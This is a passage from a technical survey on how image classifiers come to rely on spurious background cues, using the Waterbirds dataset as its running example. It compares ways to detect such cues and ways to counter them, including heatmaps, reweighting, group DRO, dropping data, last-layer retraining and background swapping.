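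The maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, even though these networks ignored it when choosing a class. On the dog photographs, their maps matched the ideal map with scores of 0.73 to 0.81, almost as well as the reliant networks' maps. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a network relied on it. A map could likewise highlight a conspicuous lake behind a bird even if the network ignored the lake.

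Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The study tested SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Concept scores measure how strongly a class responds to a feature that the user has named and illustrated with examples. The table gives the median ratings.

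| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the network that relied on the cue a middling 3, one point lower than people who saw only predictions. The heatmaps may have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. A warning didn't lower the rating further. Only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected the network, and concept scores require the user to name the cue in advance.

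A heatmap can also fail to show why a network made an error when the cue it relies on is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training images. When the network misclassified a sheep in a picture without the patch, the heatmap highlighted the sheep. The cause of the error was in the training data, so the paper's method also searches the training images for influential regions. Similarly, if a network misclassifies a cow on a beach because there is no grass, the heatmap may highlight the cow or the sand but can't highlight the missing grass.

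Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They also criticised the similarity scores. In one check, the measure meant for unknown cues gave ideal heatmaps and pure noise almost the same score (0.991 and 0.996). Instead, for each of three cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 normal ones on simple drawn shapes, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on images from the cue's class that lacked the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

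This shows that the maps contain evidence of reliance, but it doesn't give developers a way to find an unknown cue, because training the classifier on the maps took dozens of networks with a known cue. Cardozo and colleagues call for new techniques that could use the information in the maps.

Heatmaps are still useful for checking a visible cue that someone already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the cue and computing the map for the class that the cue suggests. For Waterbirds, that means taking images of landbirds on water and finding which pixels favour "waterbird". Because of the false alarms, a highlighted lake supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, and an unremarkable map of an ordinary photograph provides very little evidence either way.

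### Images that the network gets wrong

A second approach is to find the minority images themselves. If a network predicts "waterbird" from water, it will misclassify landbirds on water, so the images it misclassifies should include many minority images.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show why this works best early in training. They followed a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds and recorded its average output for whole pictures of landbirds on land, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The response to the backgrounds settled much faster than the response to the birds. For a simplified network, they also prove that minority images have an expected loss above $\log 2$ (about 0.69) early on, and majority images one below it. That value is the loss from giving both classes a probability of one half.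 The proof requires that

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of majority images, $\beta_s$ is the strength of the background cue and $\beta_c$ is the strength of the object's features. At 95%, as in Waterbirds, the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. At 60%, it has to be five times as strong. The theory treats both strengths as unknown, so a developer can't check the condition in advance.

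*Just Train Twice* (2021) applies the idea by training a standard network, collecting the images it misclassifies and giving them more weight in a second round of training. Choosing when to collect them is difficult because a network trained for long enough, like that of Sagawa and colleagues, makes no errors on its training images. Developers usually choose the moment using validation images with group labels, so the method still needs some of the labelling it was meant to avoid.

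Other errors have nothing to do with the background, such as those caused by blurred birds, birds half hidden by reeds or wrong labels. These can outnumber the errors on minority images if the network relies little on the background or the classes are hard to tell apart.

### Images whose predictions change easily

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, a short note from August 2026, proposes a signal that is still available at the end of training. His reasoning is that one shared rule covers the majority images, while the network has to memorise the exceptions one by one. A memorised answer should be more fragile. He therefore blurs every training image by a fixed amount and flags those whose predicted class changes:

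$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction for the blurred image differs from the original one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method needs only two predictions per image and no group labels. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width. The table shows the results for the Waterbirds training set, with the last column calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Group | Training images | Share flagged | Number flagged |
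|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 256 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 130 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 39 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 37 |

The method flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images. The flagged set is still useful to a person looking through it, because about half of its waterbirds have land behind them, compared with 5% of waterbirds in the whole training set. Among landbirds, the share on water rises from 5% to 34%.

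Kumar then retrained the network so that flagged and unflagged images of each class counted equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups, so the false alarms did limited damage. However, he trained the network only once with each method, on one dataset, and did not compare his method with earlier ones under matched conditions or test other amounts of blur.

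The choice of blur may matter a great deal. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes, so it can erase a bird's beak and plumage while leaving the lake recognisable. This could change minority predictions whether or not the network memorised those images. If the spurious cue were a fine texture or a small watermark, blurring would remove the cue instead, and predictions on the majority images might flip. Kumar reports preliminary evidence that the signal is weaker earlier in training, which fits his explanation, but leaves a systematic test for later.

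### Clusters within a class

A third way to find groups is to look at how the network arranges the images of one class. Before its final layer, a network converts each image into a list of numbers called features, and images that look alike to the network have similar features. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, average the features of each class to find its centre. They then compare the distance from each image $x$ to the centre of its own class with the distance to the nearest other centre:

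$$d(x) = \lVert x - C_{\text{own}} \rVert^2 - \lVert x - C_{\text{other}} \rVert^2$$

If $d(x)$ is positive, the image lies closer to another class than to its own and goes into the presumed minority group. For example, a landbird on water may lie closer to the average waterbird than to the average landbird.

In their simplified model, this split is exact if the spurious feature is strong enough. This condition has the same form as the one Fazla and Hashemi derive for early errors. Both methods are therefore likely to miss a cue that is weaker than the object's own features, or one that matches the label only slightly more often than not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker cues may limit their method.

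On Waterbirds, using the two groups to adjust the features and retrain the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1%. When randomly chosen groups replaced the real ones in the feature adjustment, worst-group accuracy reached only 74.0%, so the split had picked up something relevant. The method was also tested on chest X-rays without specifying a cue in advance. Heatmaps made afterwards showed the original network focusing on medical devices, which identified them as the suspected cue.

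Other methods cluster features from a separate network. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images with similar features in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The paired images share a background even when the birds look quite different. *SAGE* (2026) reports that clusters of CLIP features match the known spurious cue with over 90% purity on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The match was weaker for cats and dogs, perhaps because those animals differ so much that the clusters reflect the animal as well as the scene.

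A purity above 90% does not by itself show that the clusters separate images by background. Purity usually means the share of images that have the most common background in their cluster. On Waterbirds, a single cluster containing all the waterbirds would already be 95% pure. A developer needs to know whether the rare images end up in a cluster of their own.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heatmaps of many images, and a person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones show a spurious cue. All images in a cluster get the same group label. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations and found that it struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. The difficulty with imbalance is a serious limitation,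 since rare groups are the ones developers most want to find.

Newer methods try to name the cues automatically:

- *UNBOX* (2026) uses only a network's output probabilities and came up with "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.
- *ConceptScope* (2025) looks for visual concepts tied to particular classes and marks where they appear in the image. It identified planted cues more accurately than three earlier methods.
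- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird".

Even after a cue has been named, someone must judge whether it is spurious, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that this takes knowledge of the subject.

### Turning a suspicion into a test

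None of these methods puts the same object in front of another real background. LIME comes closest when it greys out the lake behind a duck, but the grey itself may affect the prediction. The searches for errors, fragile predictions and clusters don't separate the object from its background, so a bird may be flagged only because it is hard to recognise. A cluster of lake scenes shows that the features contain information about lakes, but the final layer may give that information little weight. CLIP clusters are even weaker evidence because they don't involve the classifier under test.

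Once a developer suspects a specific cue, however, a swap test needs only a small number of masks. If the flagged waterbirds stand on land unusually often, the developer can outline 50 waterbirds by hand and paste each one onto several land and water scenes. Swaps between scenes of the same type serve as the control for the flip rate.

The 50 birds should be a random sample of all waterbirds, not just the flagged ones. Kumar's method flags images whose predictions change easily, so many of those predictions would probably flip on almost any new background. Testing only the flagged birds would exaggerate the classifier's dependence on the background.

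Finding no exceptions also doesn't show that the network ignores the background. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, there are no exceptions to misclassify, flag or cluster. Yet training on such a set encourages reliance on the background most strongly, as in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment without minority images. Grounds for suspicion then have to come from a heatmap or from someone who knows where and how the photographs were taken.

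## Collecting or upweighting examples of the rare cases

A developer whose classifier fails on waterbirds on land can take more photographs of them or give the existing ones more weight in training. Both can work, but new photographs help only if they show the rare pairing of bird and background, and a large network can memorise a few heavily weighted images without changing how it classifies new images.

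### Rare classes and rare pairings

Adding images to balance the classes can strengthen the background cue if the new images all show the usual background. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds are the rarer class, with 1,113 of the 4,795 images, and only 56 of them are on land. Suppose someone balances the classes by adding 2,569 photographs of waterbirds, all on water because that is where the birds usually are. Each class then has 3,682 images, but the share of waterbirds that appear on land falls from 5% to 1.5%, and a rule that uses only the background gets 96.7% of the training images right instead of 95.0%.

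To break the link between class and background, each class has to appear equally often on land and water. That requires 1,001 new photographs of waterbirds on land and 3,314 of landbirds on water. The total, 4,315, is nearly the size of the existing dataset, which is one reason researchers also generate such images artificially. With the added photographs, waterbirds would still be the rarer class, but the background would no longer help predict the class.

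Dropping images to even out the classes can also lower worst-group accuracy. In Waterbirds, randomly cutting the landbird images from 3,682 to 1,113 keeps only about 56 of the 184 that show landbirds on water. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with this method, compared with 85.5% for standard training.

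Adding data can also create a background cue. Suppose foxes appear in half of the photographs from one wildlife camera, so the scene doesn't help predict whether a fox is present. If a survey team adds photographs from a second camera where foxes appear in 90%, a network trained on the combined set can predict "fox" whenever it recognises the second camera's scene, and be right for nine in ten of that camera's photographs. More data is therefore not always better. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hulkund and colleagues (2025) and Shen and colleagues (2024) in which a subset of the data gave better results for a particular use than the full dataset.

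### What each new photograph is worth

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, measured how the error on one part of the data falls as that part grows. They trained classifiers on subsets of different sizes and mixes, then fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + c_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from part $g$, $n$ is the total number, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks only with more examples from part $g$, the second shrinks with more examples of any kind, and $c_g$ is the error that more data cannot remove.

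In one experiment, the classifier had to tell whether the subject of a small photograph moves by air or by land, and the two parts were animals and vehicles. The second term was practically zero, so only images of animals reduced the error on animals. The exponent $p_g$ for animals was 0.47, so each doubling of the animal images cut the error by about 28%. For photographs of skin lesions from patients aged 55 or over, it was 0.20, and each doubling cut the error by about 13%. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many images of animals but 32 times as many images of these lesions.

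If waterbirds on land followed the same curve as the animals, the first 56 new photographs would remove 28% of the error on them. The last 56 on the way to 1,057 would remove only 2.5% of what was left. A team with a small budget can therefore get much of the benefit long before the groups are equal. (This is only an illustration, because the curve for animals was fitted to sets with at least 500 images of each part.)

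The formula also gives a reason to collect rare cases when only average accuracy matters. If the parts differ in nothing but their frequency, Rolf and colleagues show that the average error is lowest when each part's share of the training set is proportional to

$$\gamma_g^{\,1/(p+1)}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is its share of the cases that the classifier will meet in use. With an exponent of 0.5 and the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land should make up 3.8% of the training images even though they are only 1.2% of the birds in use.

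Rolf and colleagues suggest collecting a small pilot sample and using the fitted formula to plan the rest. They tried this with book reviews of two genres, starting from 2,500 reviews of each. On average, the mix that the formula recommended gave a lower error on the worse genre than an equal mix or one that followed the genres' natural frequencies. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 5,000 reviews ranged from 0.02% to 4%, so a pilot can indicate which group needs more examples but not exactly how many.

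For some groups, extra training images do not improve accuracy. Alloula and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of one subset from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate on older patients whether they made up none or all of its training set. A skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source. Neither a subset's rarity in earlier training nor the network's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether it would benefit from more images.

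A better predictor was how far the network's features separated the two subsets within each class. Alloula and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two subsets that fall in any one region of feature space. It is 0 if the subsets are indistinguishable and 1 if they do not overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every class, and two classifiers use the same features but had different mixes of the subsets in training, then

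$$|\Delta\,\text{accuracy}_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta\,\text{overall accuracy}|$$

If the distance is 0.05 and overall accuracy is equal, changing the mix can move a subset's accuracy by at most 10 points. The correlation between separation and benefit also held in experiments that trained whole networks. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

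For Waterbirds, this suggests comparing the features of waterbirds on land with those of waterbirds on water before paying for new photographs. If the two sets nearly coincide, the background has little influence on the final layer, and more photographs of the rare pairing are unlikely to help. But the subsets in these experiments were mostly not spurious cues for the label, so applying the result to background dependence is an extrapolation. The estimated distance also tends to be too high for small groups. Alloula and colleagues warn about this for a group of 60 images, and there are only 56 waterbirds on land.

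### Balancing the groups in an existing dataset

A developer who can't collect more images can balance the groups by dropping images from the larger ones, repeating images in the smaller ones, or giving each image a weight. The table shows what this involves for Waterbirds. The weights in the last column are relative to a landbird on land, which has a weight of 1.

| Group | Images now | New images to match the class's majority | Left after dropping | Weight per image |
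|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0 | 56 | 1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0 | 56 | 3.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3,314 | 56 | 19 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1,001 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 4,795 | 4,315 | 224 | |

With weights, training minimises the average of the four group losses instead of the average over all images:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

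The training program often gets the same effect by drawing images from each group equally often, so it repeatedly shows the network the same 56 waterbirds on land. All of these options need some images in every group, because a dataset with no waterbirds on land has none to repeat or reweight.

Weighting has a statistical drawback because a quarter of the total loss now depends on 56 images. A mislabeled image among them counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land. In survey statistics, the effective size of a weighted sample is usually calculated as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which for Waterbirds is about 650 images. Rolf and colleagues also found that weighting rare parts of the data improved accuracy less than having a well-composed training set from the start.

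By this measure, dropping images looks even worse, since it leaves only 224. Yet Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by dropping images and 87.6% by drawing equally from each group. The difference is within the spread between runs, but it is surprising that a network trained on less than 5% of the images did as well. The likely explanation involves memorisation.

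### Minimising the largest group loss

Equal weights don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the network whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, also developed a practical way to train networks for this objective. The program keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with all the weights adding up to 1. After drawing an image from group $g$, it updates the group's weight and then the network:

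$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Between these two updates, it rescales the group weights so they add up to 1 again. The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of each step. Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.01 and the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for landbirds on land. After 100 updates per group, waterbirds on land would have 6.7 times the weight of landbirds on land. As the network improves on a group, that group's weight grows more slowly than the others.

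For simple models with a convex loss, some set of fixed weights would lead to the same solution. Sagawa and colleagues show with a small counterexample that this need not be true for other losses, such as those of neural networks. In their tests on Waterbirds, group DRO did slightly better than equal weights:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7% | 97.0% |
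| Equal group weights | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |

Average accuracy falls because a network that ignores the background loses a cue that is right for 95% of images when the groups appear in the same proportions as in the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression models, between reliance on a spurious cue and error on data that resemble the training set. A small loss of average accuracy therefore does not mean that the remedy has failed.

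### Why a large network can ignore the weights

For the results in the table, Sagawa and colleagues limited how closely the networks could fit the training images. When they used the usual settings and trained until the network got practically every training image right, group DRO was much less effective. On CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair and the smallest group is blond men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and standard training. On Waterbirds, group DRO still helped, but it reached only 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training.

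Weighting has little effect once the network fits all the training images, because every loss is then close to zero. Multiplying a loss of 0.0001 by 62 gives 0.006, which is still too small to change the network much. For some linear classifiers, the weights make no difference to the final boundary. If such a classifier can fit all the training data and training continues without any limit on the size of its parameters, it ends up at the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on where the images lie, so repeating an image doesn't move it either.

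A network can fit the training images without learning to recognise the birds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, with equal group weights, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group test errors above 60%. The same happened with simple classifiers on Waterbirds, where the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small classifier and 42.4% for the best large one.

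Their explanation is that a large network tends towards the solution that requires it to memorise the fewest images. As an invented example, suppose one bird in ten is too blurred or unusual for the network to recognise. The network would then have to memorise about 480 of the 4,795 images if it relied on the bird, but only the 240 minority images if it relied on the background. Upweighting or repeating the minority images doesn't change these numbers, because the network classifies a memorised image correctly whatever its weight and only has to memorise a repeated image once.

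Dropping images or adding new photographs changes how many images the network would have to memorise if it relied on the background, compared with relying on the bird. In the balanced set of 224, the background is misleading for 112 images, while only about 22 birds are hard to recognise. With the 4,315 additional images, the network would have to memorise 4,555 exceptions if it relied on the background, but only about 910 hard birds if it relied on the bird. This is a reason to expect 1,001 new photographs of waterbirds on land to help more than 1,001 copies of the old ones.

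Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this argument for a linear classifier with many random extra features it can use to memorise examples. The size of the classifier's weights depends on the number of minority examples if it relies on the spurious cue, and on the total number of examples if it relies on the object. Training favours small weights, so it favours the cue when exceptions are few. But the proof guarantees a high worst-group error only if minority examples make up at most one in 2,001. In Waterbirds they make up 5%, so the evidence for datasets like it comes from the experiments and simulations.

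In those experiments, dropping images to balance the groups made larger networks perform better again. A wide network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a narrow network trained on all of them. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger models also did better on the worst group in simulations where the groups were the same size from the start.

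*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for widest-margin classifiers, cutting all groups to the same size can reduce the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group is likely to contain more extreme images, and these can determine where the widest-margin boundary lies. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' suspicion that larger samples need larger weights because they contain more odd cases.

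### Regularisation and early stopping

Dropping images is not the only way to prevent memorisation. Regularisation makes it harder for a network to fit every training image, most simply by adding a penalty on large weights:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{training loss} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Sagawa and colleagues raised the regularisation strength $\lambda$ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.6% with group DRO but fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with standard training. When a network can't fit every image, standard training leads to errors on the minority groups because they contribute little to the average loss. Regularisation therefore helps only when the objective gives those groups enough weight.

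Stopping early works in a similar way. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% on the worst group, compared with 6.7% for standard training.

Even a regularised network overfits small groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss in the group DRO objective. With $C = 2$, the best of the values they compared, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training then keeps prioritising the smaller group until its loss is well below that of the larger one. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

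Idrissi and colleagues point out that drawing equally from the groups and stopping early has much the same effect as dropping images. Their best run of this kind on CelebA stopped after about three passes, when the network had seen only 44% of the majority images. Their best such run on Waterbirds also stopped after about three passes. If a pass is 4,795 draws, the network had by then seen each waterbird on land about 64 times, while more than a third of the landbirds on land had not been shown at all.

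Some methods depend on such precautions more than others. Idrissi and colleagues found that removing early stopping and strong penalties lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.0 points with equal drawing, 10.3 with group DRO and 1.5 with dropping, averaged over two image and two text datasets. They recommend trying dropping first, since it is also much faster. A pass through the reduced data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for standard training.

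### Looking for memorised images inside the network

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to find where in a network this memorisation happens. They studied a ResNet-50 after standard training on Waterbirds. It correctly classified 47.8% of the landbirds on water in the training set but 35.7% in the test set. For waterbirds on land, accuracy was 69.6% in training and 57.0% in testing. For the majority groups, training and test accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

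They then switched off the one, two or three channels (units that each detect one pattern across the image) to which a group's loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups but by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Accuracy on new minority images stayed fairly stable, which is consistent with those channels only storing particular training images. But the network misclassified more than half of the training images of landbirds on water, so it hadn't memorised most of them. Predictions for minority images may also be closer to the boundary between the classes, which would make them easier to change with other kinds of damage to the network too.

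*FairDropout* gives stronger evidence because it compares two settings of the same network. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) divide the channels in one layer into a shared part, which is active for every image, and a private part. They give each training image a fixed random selection of the private channels, so the network can store details of that image there, and they switch all the private channels off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was around 45% with the private channels on and around 80% with them off. Training did not require group labels. The result shows that memorisation hurts minority groups, but it doesn't concern backgrounds directly because the spurious cue in CelebA is gender.

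### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still contain enough information to recognise the bird. Last-layer retraining, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), uses that information without retraining the whole network. As Nanfack and Belilovsky describe it, a developer first trains a network in the standard way. The developer then retrains only the final layer, which turns features into a prediction, on a validation set with groups of equal size.

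Suppose a network uses two features, $b$, which is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 otherwise, and $s$, which is +1 for a water scene and −1 for a land scene. Standard training might produce the score $0.4b + 0.8s$, where a positive score means "waterbird". A duck in a forest then scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Retraining on the balanced images shifts weight from $s$ to $b$, because $s$ is unrelated to the class in those images, and the duck's score becomes positive.

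It is important to retrain the last layer on images that the network hasn't already trained on. If the network has memorised the minority images, it may already classify them correctly, and retraining on them would then barely change the last layer. The new images also need group labels. Training on these labelled images gives last-layer retraining an advantage in comparisons, because other methods typically use the labelled validation images only to choose settings.

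Retraining the last layer can't recover information that isn't in the features. If the network produces the same features for ducks and woodpeckers, no choice of weights in that layer can separate them. The bound that Alloula and colleagues proved also applies here, so if the features of a class hardly differ between land and water, the balance of the groups in the retraining set makes little difference.

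### Retraining without group labels

Two-stage retraining, as in *Just Train Twice*, trains a second network on a dataset that repeats the images the first network misclassified. If the first network relied only on the background, it would misclassify exactly the 240 minority images. Repeating each one 20 times would give 1,120 waterbirds on land against 1,057 on water, and 3,680 landbirds on water against 3,498 on land. The same number of repeats roughly balances the backgrounds in both classes because the background matches the bird in 95% of each.

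In practice, the first network also misclassifies other images, and the method repeats those too. Ten mislabelled photographs would become 200 wrong examples. A large second network can also memorise the copied minority images, just as it can memorise images with extra weight. After tuning both methods equally on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues found no clear benefit from two-stage retraining, which scored 85.6% compared with 85.5% for standard training.

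Another possibility is to drop images without knowing the groups. Existing methods for choosing a small training set usually score each image by how hard it is for the network. Fazla and Hashemi show that on Waterbirds such scores mostly reflect the background, so an ordinary bird can appear difficult just because it is in an unusual place. They therefore use two networks to score the background and the bird separately:

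1. The first network trains with extra weight on the images that it already finds easy, which pushes it towards the background cue.
2. The second network's output is added to the logarithm of the first network's probabilities before the loss is calculated. Where the background already gives the right answer, there is little left to learn, so the second network has to concentrate on the bird.

Each network's accumulated training losses then show how hard the background and the bird are in each image. Fazla and Hashemi used these losses to select 10% of the Waterbirds images, about 480, and trained a standard network on them. Its worst-group accuracy was 11.33 points higher than a standard network trained on all the images. A random selection of the same size would contain only about 24 minority images, so the choice of images must matter a lot.

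### Comparing results across studies

How much these methods appear to help depends heavily on the standard training that researchers compare them with. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list results for group DRO on Waterbirds from an earlier benchmark. Here they are next to the results from the two older studies, all for a pretrained ResNet-50:

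| Source | Standard training | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 points |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 points |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 points |

Standard training varies by 22 points, which is more than the gains reported for most remedies. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, including standard training, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. That probably explains much of their high baseline. It also means that their "standard training" used group labels to choose settings, although not to train the network.

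When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings without those labels, using average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy averaged over their four datasets fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 19.7 for two-stage retraining and 10.4 for dropping images from the larger groups. A developer who can label only a few hundred images by background should therefore start with the validation set.

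A method that does well on Waterbirds may do badly on other datasets. Park and colleagues tested several methods on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. Standard training reached 82.6% accuracy on the worst group, and group DRO reached 85.6%. A method called PDE, which first trains on a small part of the data and then gradually adds the rest, scored 90.3% on Waterbirds but 78.1% on MetaShift, which is lower than standard training.

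Park and colleagues' method builds on the group DRO loss. It calculates how the average features of a class differ between backgrounds, and how the average features of two classes differ on the same background. It then penalises the last layer for using the first kind of difference and rewards it for using the second. This method had the best worst-group accuracy in their comparison on both datasets, with 91.2% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on MetaShift. The MetaShift result, however, is only 1.1 points higher than group DRO's and 4.1 points higher than standard training's.

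## Putting training objects on other backgrounds

A developer with only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land can make more by cutting waterbirds out of lake photographs and pasting them into forest scenes. Background swapping does this for a whole training set. It needs no new photographs, and it works even if none of the existing ones shows a waterbird on land. However, the classifier also learns from any mistakes in the cutting and pasting.

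### The swapping algorithm

Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Obtain a mask for each training image.
2. Cut out the object, which keeps its class label.
3. Fill the hole that the object leaves, so that the rest of the image becomes a complete background.
4. During training, draw an object, then draw a background without regard to the object's class.
5. Paste the object onto the background and train on the result in the standard way.

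If $m_i$ is the mask of image $x_i$, with 1 for the object and 0 elsewhere, and $b_j$ is the filled background of another image, the new training image is

$$\tilde{x} = m_i \odot x_i + (1 - m_i) \odot b_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The independent draw in step 4 makes every type of background equally likely behind every class:

$$P(\text{land} \mid \text{waterbird}) = P(\text{land} \mid \text{landbird}) = P(\text{land})$$

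If Waterbirds had no minority images, it would contain only 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the background would always identify the class. A background drawn at random from all 4,555 images would show land 76.8% of the time, whichever bird was placed on it, so it would carry no information about the class. The dataset must therefore include both land and water backgrounds, but neither class has to appear on both. Drawing backgrounds only from images of the same class would leave the correlation unchanged.

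Memorisation is also less of a problem with swapping than with repeated images. The pairings of bird and background change with every pass through the data, so a network can't rely on the background and memorise a fixed list of exceptions. But swapping adds no new birds. If the 1,113 waterbirds in the full training set don't include some species, the classifier may fail on those species whatever the background.

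Most training programs already crop, flip or recolour their images, but these changes leave the bird and its lake together.

### Training on random backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues also used the random swap for training, and compared the resulting network with one trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs. The network trained on swaps was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on test images with random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate on images where the background always came from a particular wrong class. The larger gain makes sense because about one in nine random backgrounds still comes from the object's own class.

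The network trained on images with swapped backgrounds classified about 15% of images correctly from the background alone, compared with 11% for guessing. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 43.6% correctly, though it was trained on the larger nine-class set.

Training on swaps lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. The network's accuracy was about 71% on the two swaps and varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contain the object, so it was at most about 75% on the original photographs, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training. Part of this loss comes from giving up the background as a cue, which works in those photographs. Group DRO has lower average accuracy for the same reason. Another part probably comes from training only on edited images with rough outlines, which a developer can avoid by mixing in unedited photographs.

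### Masks from a few hundred rough labels

Masks take the most work in this algorithm. Waterbirds comes with them, but most datasets don't. For Automated Background Swapping, a method from June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer had one person label 287 of the 4,795 training images by marking which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contained part of the bird, rather than tracing outlines. This took a little over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image. A small network, the detector, learned from these grids to estimate the probability that a square contains part of a bird, and then produced masks for the whole training set.

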